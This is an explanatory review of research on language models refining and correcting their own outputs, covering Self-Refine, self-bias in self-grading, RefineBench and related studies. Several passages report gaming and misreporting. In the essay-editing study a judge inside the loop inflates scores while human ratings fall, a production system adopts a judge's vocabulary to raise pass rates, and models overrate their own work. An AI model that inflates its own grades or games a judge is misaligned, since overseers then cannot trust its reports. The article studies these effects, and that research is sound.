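Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4. In one task, sentiment reversal, the model rewrites a positive review as a negative one or vice versa. In another, constrained generation, it writes a passage that uses 20 to 30 given words. Each cell in the table gives the score for the first attempt and then for Self-Refine.

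| Task | Measure | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | share preferred | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | share preferred | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Acronyms for a title | share preferred | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
| Code readability | well-named variables | 37.4 → 51.3 | 27.7 → 63.1 | 27.4 → 56.2 |
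| Constrained generation | coverage of the given words | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Code optimisation | programs made faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | problems solved | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

The first three rows give the share of head-to-head comparisons that each version won, with ties making up the rest. GPT-4's revised replies won about three comparisons in four, but that figure doesn't measure how much better they were. The paper's headline gain of about 20 points averages these winning margins with gains in accuracy and coverage, so it has no clear unit.

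A language model, mainly GPT-4, judged these comparisons. Its choices matched those of the Self-Refine researchers in 82% of cases for sentiment, 71% for dialogue and 68% for acronyms. The researchers judged 150 pairs per task without knowing which method had produced which output. They preferred the Self-Refine version by 75% to 21% for sentiment, 48% to 20% for dialogue and 45% to 12% for acronyms.

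In a separate comparison of 100 dialogue replies, people also preferred the revised replies, but by smaller margins than the model judge, which suggests that the judge exaggerated the gain. For GPT-3.5, people preferred the revised reply 36 times and the first one 23 times, a margin of 13 points, compared with the model judge's 27. For GPT-4, the margin was 38 points for people and 49 for the model judge.

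In the sentiment task, refinement barely changed how often GPT-3.5's reviews matched the target sentiment. When the researchers ran a standard sentiment classifier over the reviews, the first attempts matched 100% of positive targets and 92% of negative ones, compared with 100% and 93.6% after refinement. The judge preferred stronger and more colourful language. In one GPT-4 run, the critique described the review as already very negative and added, "But try again to make it even more negative!"

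### Why writing gained and mathematics did not

ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good for 94% of the mathematics problems, although about 25% of its answers were wrong. Even if every objection it raised was justified, it missed at least 19 of every 25 wrong answers. Madaan and colleagues explain that a mathematical error can be confined to one line of a solution that otherwise looks good.

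Self-Refine also tested using the answer key so that the model revised only wrong answers. GPT-3.5 then gained 4.8 points, ChatGPT 1.4 and GPT-4 0.7. Finding the errors was therefore only part of the difficulty, since the models often failed to correct answers already identified as wrong. Later experiments on reasoning without outside feedback found losses as well as small gains.

Open-ended writing is easier to improve this way. Almost any reply could be more specific or more engaging, so a critic nearly always has something useful to suggest, and a rewrite seldom turns a good reply into a wrong one. Constrained generation has an objective standard, but checking a passage for missing words is much easier than checking a proof for a bad step.

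Weak first attempts also made the gains larger. The writing prompt for dialogue is meant to list desirable traits, but two entries seem to come from criticisms of a bad reply. They define an interesting response as one that "is not interesting" and an engaging response as one that "does not encourage further conversation". In the prompt's first example, the reply to a question about why kebabs are special is "That's just the way it is", which is scored 17 out of 30 in the critique prompt.

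Constrained generation has a similar problem. Each example in the printed writing prompt pairs five words with a sentence, but the prompt contains no instruction to use every word. The critique prompt includes a direct question about which words are missing. Some of the gain may therefore come from stating the requirement for the first time, which a better writing prompt could have done without extra rounds. The experiments don't measure how much of the gain this explains.

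### Specific critiques, and the gain per round

Madaan and colleagues tested whether the content of the critique matters by first replacing it with a generic comment, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and then removing it while still letting the model rewrite.

| Task and model | Specific critique | Generic critique | No critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code optimisation, ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
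| Sentiment reversal, ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronyms, GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific critiques scored highest in every row, though only the sentiment differences are large. In code optimisation, ChatGPT started at 23.9, so rewriting without a critique accounted for 0.9 of the 3.6 points gained with specific critiques. The paper's margin of error on each of these scores is about 3.5 points, so the ranking of the three versions on code could be due to chance.

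Most of the benefit came early. The average score across the three models on code optimisation rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then to 27.9 and 28.8. On constrained generation, it rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then to 46.7 and 49.7. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, a 2026 analysis of when to end such loops, also reports smaller gains with each round for three newer models, while cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

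On some tasks, scores also rose and fell between attempts. The model gave its four attempts at one acronym total scores of 11, 17, 12 and 17. The totals varied mostly because some of the acronyms were easier to pronounce than others. Self-Refine therefore picks the best-scoring acronym instead of the last one.

The researchers read 35 failures in mathematics and code optimisation to see which step was at fault. In 33% the critique put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. In the remaining 6% the critique was good but the model carried it out badly. Among 35 successes, a third came after a partly incorrect critique, so the rewriting step can make up for a flawed one.

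On writing tasks, improvement seems to depend more on the rewriter than on the critic. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, varied one role at a time on WritingBench, a benchmark of open-ended writing. A larger critic wrote critiques that a model judge rated higher, but the revised texts improved only slightly more than before. Giving the same critiques to a larger rewriter produced clearly larger gains. A good critique is of limited use if the writer can't act on it, which is one reason to train a critic for a particular writer.

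Self-Refine also failed with Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna often couldn't produce a critique in the required format, and even with a good critique, it tended to repeat its old output or invent a conversation. Letting ChatGPT criticise and rewrite Vicuna's mathematics answers raised accuracy from 24.2% to 40.5%. However, ChatGPT scored 74.8% when it answered alone, so it did worse when it started from Vicuna's answers.

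### When the model scores its own revisions

Self-Refine uses the model's scores to decide when to stop and, in some tasks, which attempt to return. One example in the acronym prompt revises "CSCE" to "CSCLE" and raises the total score from 20 to 23 out of 25. The whole increase comes from the mark for being well known, which goes from 2 to 5, even though both marks carry the comment that the acronym is not well known. A model that imitates this example may give a revision a higher score whether or not it is better.

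Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured the problem over ten rounds. They tested six models on translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, on constrained generation, and on problems from MATH. They defined self-bias as the average difference between the model's score for its own output, $\hat\theta_i$, and the true score, $\theta_i$:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i\right)$$

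A positive value means the model overrates its work. A second statistic, distance skewness, ranges from 0, when overestimates and underestimates are symmetrical, to 1, when every error has the same size and direction.

Each translation lost one point for a minor error and five for a major one, down to a minimum of −25. Most of the analysis replaced human scores with an automatic metric that compares each translation with a reference. As a check, a graduate student scored samples of Yoruba translations from before the first round and after the tenth.

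| Model | Bias before refinement | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The student found no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations, so the growing gap came from the models' own scores. According to another automatic metric, the translations did become more fluent and easier to understand, and the models may have been rewarding that.

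One of the sentences was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 first wrote of "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which both GPT-4 and the human rater scored −11. After two rounds, GPT-4 had changed this to "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", which is just as contradictory. The human rater still scored it −11, but GPT-4 now scored it 0, a perfect mark.

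Part of the growth in bias comes from the procedure, which accepted a revision only when the model scored it higher than the previous version. Scores contain random error, so this rule tends to keep versions that the model happens to overrate, even if the model has no preference for its own work. Another experiment in the paper supports this interpretation. Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B produce several independent translations and choose the one it rated best, without rewriting any. Bias rose from 8.8 with one translation to 20.9 with 32.

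Some evidence suggests that models also prefer text in their own style. GPT-4 and Gemini scored another system's translations too harshly on average. When each model paraphrased those translations, their quality fell, but the model scored its paraphrases as improvements.

Accurate outside feedback largely solved the problem. Xu and colleagues gave the models critiques from InstructScore, a trained evaluator that compares a translation with the reference and marks each error's location, type and severity, without supplying the correction. With this feedback, GPT-4 changed the rats in its translation to "4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic that were diabetic" in two rounds, and the human score rose to −1. This is a best case, because real translation jobs don't come with a reference, but it does show that GPT-4 was able to fix the sentence and that its own critique had been preventing it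 from doing so.

### The essay-editing experiment

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a model judge with paid human readers over several rounds of editing. Reward hacking means that a score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stays flat or falls. The term usually describes training, but the model's weights did not change in this study.

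The researchers started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. For five rounds, a model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and wrote suggestions, and the same model acting as author revised it. Both roles had a rubric covering style, depth, details and conventions (grammar and punctuation). The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately.

Twenty-three annotators with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric. Three of them read each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay, so they couldn't assume that a later one was better. A second model judge also scored each version separately. It did not see the earlier exchanges, and its scores did not influence the next revision.

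With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop scored the original essays close to how people did, but scored the edited versions much higher, while human scores had fallen by the last round. The judge outside the loop was the same model, yet its scores stayed close to the human ones. So the inflation came from taking part in the loop, not merely from using a language model as a judge. People and the judge inside the loop agreed on steady improvement only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, human scores levelled off after one round or later declined.

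In a sample run, GPT-3.5 revised an essay about a student who fails to gather a choral speaking team for practice. The first revision mostly rephrased the essay, changing "The wind was howling so loudly" to "The wind howled loudly", yet the judge raised the mark for details from 5 to 8. Two rounds later, GPT-3.5 returned the essay unchanged, despite an instruction not to copy it. The judge repeated its previous opening paragraph of praise word for word but cut the mark for details from 9 to 7.

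The most important condition was how much history the judge and the author shared. Pan and colleagues let each role see either one or three earlier rounds. Scores diverged when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and diverged more with three than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. This is plausible, but they tested only one kind of essay, with 23 essays in each condition.

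In Self-Refine as published, the critic receives only the latest attempt, while the rewriter receives the full history. This result suggests that Self-Refine should be less prone to the problem than a single running conversation. But the models that Xu and colleagues tested received only the last round, and their bias still grew, so limiting the history does not fully solve the problem.

GPT-4 showed a milder version of the effect. The scores it gave were still too high, but human scores rose in the later rounds. The rubric may have contributed, because its description of top marks for details mentions "metaphoric language". One of GPT-4's essays, which used the phrase "the elusive butterfly of happiness", became more ornate over several rounds of revision. The judge gave it 10 for every item and praised the metaphors.

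### Newer models

The contrast between writing and mathematics doesn't hold for all later models. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), reasoning models gained 1.3 to 6 points from refinement on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, while results on open-ended tasks were mixed. Deciding when to stop is still difficult. In *RefineBench* (2025), most models stopped refining their answers after three or four turns, although the best score was still below 32%.

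*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) is the closest test of self-grading on current models. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each had to find a dataset, analyse it and write a short paper. Each model graded its own project and every other model's against a 26-item rubric. The model that wrote the project then revised it twice, using the grader's comments and a report on which of its scripts had run.

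The average score rose from 59% to 76%, with most of the gain in the first revision. A model that graded its own final project scored it about 9 points higher than the other graders did. Much of the improvement didn't depend on a critique. When other models did the grading, writers other than Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% by revising without any feedback, compared with 78% with feedback. Some of that four-point difference may come from the report on the scripts, which is outside feedback.

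Alexander also found that when the same grader scored the same project again, its marks differed by almost 4 points on average. About half of the change between rounds was within this noise. The benefit depended heavily on the writer model. Opus 5.5 gained 3 points and Haiku 4.5 gained 46, partly because Haiku started much lower. Weaker models generally didn't improve the work of stronger ones.

A model may score its own work highly because it favours itself or because it is lenient towards everyone. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) separates the two for eleven models that answer questions about images. It measures favouritism as what remains of a score after subtracting the judge's average generosity and the judged model's average quality. All eleven models favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The weakest, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave itself an extra 12.9 points.

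In other settings, leniency matters more. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had three research agents review one another's papers, and found that the harshest and most generous reviewers stayed that way whichever agent had written the paper. When the agents refined their own research ideas, Claude Code's self-assigned score rose in every round, by 2.1 points on average. Codex, the harshest reviewer, raised its score in only 35% of rounds. These figures reflect the agents' leniency as graders as much as the quality of their ideas.

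Constant favouritism or leniency raises the scores before and after revision equally, so it doesn't create a false gain, but it can still make the loop stop too early. The false gains in the essay and translation experiments came from bias that grew from round to round.

### Specific criteria and other judges

One defence is to replace an overall score with narrow yes-or-no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a particular test. They compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

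Narrow criteria produced much less self-preference than asking a judge to choose between two outputs, but about as much as asking for a score. On programming tests, most judges favoured their own programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass a failing program if it had written the program itself, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct overall, so its ratio compares two small error rates. The bias may arise because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program will misunderstand it again when judging. On simpler instructions, such as avoiding commas, the bias was statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges.

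A majority vote of five judges from different developers also reduced self-preference, though it didn't eliminate the bias. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges.

Another option is to compare each revision with the version before it and keep the old one if it is better. Without this check, the first rewrite in *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) beat the original answer 94% of the time, but later rewrites grew longer, and the ninth beat the sixth only 40% of the time. The comparison works best if the judge isn't told which version is newer. In *MaRGen* (2025), a system that writes market research reports, a reviewer model gave higher scores each round, possibly just because it was biased towards revisions. When a model compared pairs of reports without being told their order, it still preferred the later ones, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

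In *LLM Review* (2026), which tests peer feedback between models on creative writing, a model judge's average scores were also close to people's, differing by no more than 0.018 on a five-point scale. The judge agreed only moderately with people on individual pieces, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.69. Most aspects of the writing were best after three rounds.

Even a separate judge can be misled once a system adapts to a scoring method. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a production system whose revised prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. This raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system got no better at identifying defects. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training a model against its own verdicts raised its pass rate in three of five runs without making its mathematics more accurate. A different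 model also judged two of those three runs, and it too accepted more of the wrong answers.

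## Can models correct themselves without outside feedback?

Self-Refine barely changed mathematics scores because the model seldom detected its own errors. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether models could correct their own answers on reasoning tasks without outside feedback. They began by asking why a model that could correct an answer without new information wouldn't have given the right answer the first time.

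There are at least two plausible reasons why a model might be able to correct itself without outside feedback. First, checking an answer can be easier than finding it. For example, testing a proposed solution to an equation takes one substitution, while finding the solution may take many steps. Second, because a model samples its tokens at random, it may give a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. Either reason could make it worthwhile for a model to review its answers, but only if it also leaves the correct ones unchanged.

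### With and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues used separate prompts for an answer, a critique and a new answer, and ran at most two rounds. They tested on benchmarks where others had reported large gains: GSM8K, the 100 HotPotQA questions from the Reflexion experiments, and CommonSenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life.

In one version, a program checked each answer against the key and stopped the loop at the first correct one. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. These are the 2023 scores on two of the benchmarks.

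| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds, key stops the loop | Two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5% | not reported | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | not reported | 83.0% |
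| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | not reported | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | not reported | 36.5% |

Both models tested with the answer key gained accuracy, and all four models lost accuracy without it. GPT-3.5 answered the full question sets, but the other models answered samples of 200 questions, so some of the smaller losses could be due to chance. Llama-2's losses, and GPT-3.5's loss on CommonSenseQA, are far too large to be due to chance.

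The comparison undercuts the earlier claims because the gains depended on using the answer key to judge answers, as they did with Reflexion on HotPotQA. On multiple-choice questions, an answer key is enough to produce a large gain without any reasoning. A program that replaced each rejected answer with a random guess among the options not yet ruled out would fix a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in total. This would raise GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% it reached using its own critiques. GPT-4 fixed only 19% of its wrong answers, fewer than random guessing would have.

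Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. It changed its answers more often on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to look for problems can push it towards one of them. They conclude that the models could not reliably judge their own reasoning.

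"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also tested whether weak first prompts had inflated Self-Refine's gain on constrained generation. In a rerun with Self-Refine's prompts, coverage of the required words rose from 53.0% to 61.1% over seven model calls. When the information in the feedback was moved into the writing prompt, coverage reached 81.8% in a single call, and revision then lowered it to 75.1%.

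### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that such experiments had pushed models to abandon good answers. In one example, a CommonSenseQA question asked where to find a snake in tall grass, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose a field. Told to "find problems with your answer", it noted that snakes live in other places too. Then, told to improve its answer, it switched to a tropical forest. It kept the field when a more neutral prompt asked it to verify whether the response was the most appropriate one.

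Their other recommendation concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has probability $\alpha$ of approving its own answer. At temperature $T$, the probability becomes

$$p_T = \frac{\alpha^{1/T}}{\alpha^{1/T} + (1-\alpha)^{1/T}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.7, the model rejects its answer 30% of the time at temperature 1, about 16% of the time at 0.5, and never at 0. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces random reversals but doesn't improve the model's judgement. At temperature 0, the model always approves a wrong answer whose $\alpha$ is 0.7.

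With both changes, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92% to 76.00% (one more correct answer out of 1,221) when it gave its verdict before its reasons, and to 76.49% (seven more) when it gave its reasons first. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the same version of GPT-3.5 had fallen from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Most of that drop seems to have come from the procedure, so the reply succeeds as a criticism of the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can correct itself.

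The small gains may instead come from the second pass supplying reasoning that was missing from the first. In the same comparison, when the first prompt didn't ask for any reasoning, accuracy was 75.35%, and a round of revision raised it to 75.92%. The model also scored 75.92% on its first attempt when it did reason.

Zero temperature and a neutral prompt are not always enough for a model to correct itself. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature, with a prompt that said the answer could be correct or incorrect, and both models still lost accuracy. In 2026, Zhang tested the wording on 11 open models, giving each five different review instructions for the same first answers on BoolQ. All five instructions lowered average accuracy. The neutral one lowered it least, while instructions that pressed the model to switch its answer spoiled more correct answers than they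 fixed wrong ones.

### RefineBench: a thousand problems with checklists

Most of these tests used questions with one short answer, but people often ask a chatbot to improve something longer. In a set of 159,134 real queries to ChatGPT, about 10% were requests for some form of refinement. *RefineBench*, released in November 2025, tests refinement with 1,000 problems in 11 domains. They include essay questions from South Korean universities, law questions from the California bar exam, university mathematics and statistics, and problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

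Each problem has a checklist, with an average of 9.9 yes-or-no items. Some checklists came from the institutions that set the questions. For the rest, language models drafted the items from a reference answer and the researchers revised them. Six experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 items and judged 96% appropriate. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and an answer passes only if it satisfies every item. A model that met each of ten items 90% of the time, independently, would therefore pass only 35% of the problems.

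The researchers tested 34 models for up to five turns, including the first answer. In the unaided condition, the model received no feedback and could stop whenever it judged its answer good enough. In the guided condition, it was told after each turn which checklist items it had failed. The table shows the pass rates for some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | First answer | Turn five, unaided | Turn five, guided |
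|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9% | 25.5% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without guidance, no model gained more than 2.6 points, the increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash, or lost more than 2.5. With guidance, most of the larger models improved greatly, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 81.7% by its second turn. Small models such as Llama-3.1-8B benefited much less from the same guidance.

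The claim that models can't correct themselves is too broad even for the models of 2025, because the averages hide some real unaided gains. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0, although neither gained much in mathematics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench as a whole, but it improved clearly over five turns on the AIME 2024 competition problems. It had little room to improve on MATH-500.

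### Finding errors and mending them

RefineBench interprets the gap between unaided and guided scores as a sign that models can fix their answers but don't know what needs fixing. One objection is that the guidance gives away the marking criteria. An item based on the reference answer may go beyond pointing out an error and reveal what a good answer contains.

In a further condition, the researchers showed two models the whole checklist without saying which items they had failed. By turn five, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%, compared with 31.3% unaided and 94.7% guided. Llama-3.1-70B reached 48.2%, compared with 4.6% unaided and 69.7% guided. For Gemini, seeing the criteria closed about 70% of the gap between the unaided and guided scores, and the rest depended on learning which criteria it had missed.

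This supports the objection, because much of what the models lacked was knowledge of what the examiners wanted. Omitting a point that the marking scheme requires doesn't necessarily mean failing to notice a mistake. But Gemini still had to use the checklist to find faults in its answer, and it did so well enough to pass three-quarters of the problems. A stricter test would show the checklist before the first attempt, so that any later improvement came from revising alone.

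The partly guided condition supports the same conclusion. After each turn, models received feedback on only half of the checklist items. They handled those items well but struggled with the other half, where they had to find the faults themselves.

In the oracle experiment from *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, five models received much more limited feedback, only on whether their choice among four options on MalAlgoQA was right. Three of them corrected their errors no better than chance. Random guessing among the other three options would correct 33% of errors. DeepSeek-R1 (41%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than that, GPT-4o matched it, and Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large corrected errors at only about half that rate. A model can do worse than guessing only if it returns to the rejected option or favours another wrong one. For the weaker models, the feedback helped mainly by stopping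 them from changing right answers.

The same study gave the task to people, with the same instructions and no feedback. Their average accuracy rose from 83% to 88% when they revised their own answers, while none of the five models gained even one percentage point. The paper argues that revision without outside information can't reduce uncertainty about the answer. That can't be the full explanation, because the people had no outside information either, yet they got more out of the same question on a second look.

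People also improved at guessing the star rating of a film review from its text, while all five models got worse. Part of that difference came from the prompt, which asked the reviser to agree or disagree with an earlier rating. When the researchers told the model to change the rating only if it found a specific error, the decline was smaller but didn't disappear.

Detecting an error and correcting it don't have to occur together. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected just 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can correct more errors than it detects because rewriting a solution gives it another chance at the right answer, even if it noticed nothing wrong. When the models also received their own guesses about where the error was, the share corrected fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8%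 for Claude, so a mistaken guess can make a model less likely to correct an error than no guess would.

The strongest model in that comparison, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, corrected only 16.7% of its errors. A model that gets 94% of questions right mostly misses hard ones, so its correction rate is measured on different questions from a weaker model's. The low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was bad at correction.

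Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested how well models correct errors when they don't have to find them. Models had to write text with an exact number of words, with certain words in set positions, or with a fixed number of sentences that avoided some words or stayed within length limits. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, giving details such as the current and required word counts. The model could revise up to eight times.

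Averaged over the three kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 74.0% and Qwen3 1.7B in only 17.4%. Larger models did not always do better, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases and Qwen3 32B in 56.0%. Better first drafts do not fully explain the differences. In one comparison on the word-count task, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B revised the same drafts, and Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases while GLM-4 succeeded in 8.3%.

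When Qwen3 30B-A3B received requests that ranged from cutting ten words to adding twenty, its typical change in length was zero. Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft exactly. The best models of 2026 have nearly solved this kind of correction, but the feedback here identifies the exact fault, and the model can check whether it has fixed it. A model told only "Your answer is wrong" doesn't know what to fix and can't tell when it has succeeded.

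Without outside feedback, a model may stop before revising its answer. In *ATLAS* (2026), a version of Self-Refine ended the loop when the critic judged an answer correct. The critic often accepted the first draft, so on most questions the loop stopped after one critique.

### Repeating the same failure

A model can write a sensible explanation of why its attempt failed and then fail in the same way again. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested this with eight models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to invent questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of trick questions. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

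Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and couldn't copy an existing item. The model invented the questions in half of the sessions and looked for existing trick questions from outside the test in the other half. Three language models graded the results, and an item failed if any of them objected. For each failed item, the model explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice for itself and tried again.

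Of the 567 retries that failed, 85% repeated the original kind of failure. Reflection still raised the pass rate from 23% to 44%, which means that roughly a quarter of all retries succeeded. A few kinds of failure were so common that Weatherhead and colleagues estimate 75% of the failed retries would have matched the original failure by chance. The repetition rate was therefore about 11 points above chance, which is a real effect but much smaller than the 85% figure suggests.

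Retrying without advice worked about as well as retrying with keywords or step-by-step instructions that the model had written for itself. Only a written explanation of the failure did better, by about one extra item. In one session, o4-mini chose the riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It reasoned that the riddle was widely shared and not part of the test, although it is one of the standard items. After the failure, it justified the choice and submitted the riddle again. It correctly restated the rule against copying but never checked the riddle against the test items.

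In this experiment, graders identified the failed items for the models, so it doesn't test unaided correction. Unaided models would presumably have done worse. The grading is also imperfect, as it agreed only moderately with human labels on the fifth of the items that were compared.

### Recovering within a single answer

Models sometimes catch errors while they are writing. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model write the first 100 tokens of a solution and another insert an error. The first model then continued as if it had written all of the text itself, without being prompted to review it.

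In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime. The planted error changed this to 1.5, and the text went on to calculate an overtime rate of $15 an hour. Llama 3.3 70B continued: "However, the problem states she receives 1.2 times her regular rate for overtime". It then worked out the correct rate of $12.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for the seven models, with and without a planted error.

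| Model | Undisturbed | With a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 nearly always recovered, and on MATH-500 it lost only about two points. The other models lost an average of 61.6 points on GSM8K. R1 and QwQ are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Llama and Qwen had no such training but still solved more than 40% of the problems after an error. Silver and colleagues conclude that ordinary models already have the ability to recover and that training on reasoning strengthens it.

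Planted errors are probably easier to catch than a model's own. The figure of 1.5 contradicted a number in the question, which was still in the prompt. A model that misreads a question may well misread it again when it checks its answer. Silver and colleagues also point out that a different model wrote the planted errors, which may have made them look out of place.

A model may fail to correct an error because the error is in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) plants the same error either in the model's answer or in the user's message. In the paper's illustration, the model's answer already says that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model stops there. When the user makes the same claim, the model suggests using a calculator or counting blocks. The model evidently knows enough to correct the error in both cases, but it starts to check only when the error comes from the user.

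R1 can recover from mistakes within an answer, but it failed to improve across turns on RefineBench. In the second turn, 1.4% of the graded results went from wrong to right and 2.6% from right to wrong. The likely explanation is that R1 does most of its checking before it gives its first answer. Over the later turns, its reasoning became 70% shorter, and phrases that signal a check or a change of approach, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", became much rarer. By the third turn, it was mainly confirming that its existing solution was consistent.

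### Results from 2026

In Zhang's September 2026 survey of 29 open models, the effect of a single round of self-correction without outside feedback varied by model and benchmark. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Qwen3-Coder-30B had the largest gain, from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause.

Some gains of this kind may not be corrections at all. A grading program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and if it can't, it marks the answer wrong. A model that runs out of tokens before stating its answer can therefore "improve" just by stating it the second time. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy into three parts:

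$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

The first part covers questions where the program could read both the original and revised answers. The second counts right answers that became readable only after revision. The third subtracts right answers that became unreadable after revision, so it is zero or negative.

In the 12 combinations of model and task where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, changes in readability generally affected the results more than changes in content. Chen and colleagues could reverse the result by changing the prompts. Self-correction looked harmful when revisions tended to get cut off, and helpful when the prompts prevented this. The effect of changes in content was small in both cases. For models with 4 to 12 billion weights, it was close to zero. Smaller models changed their answers more,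 often for the worse.

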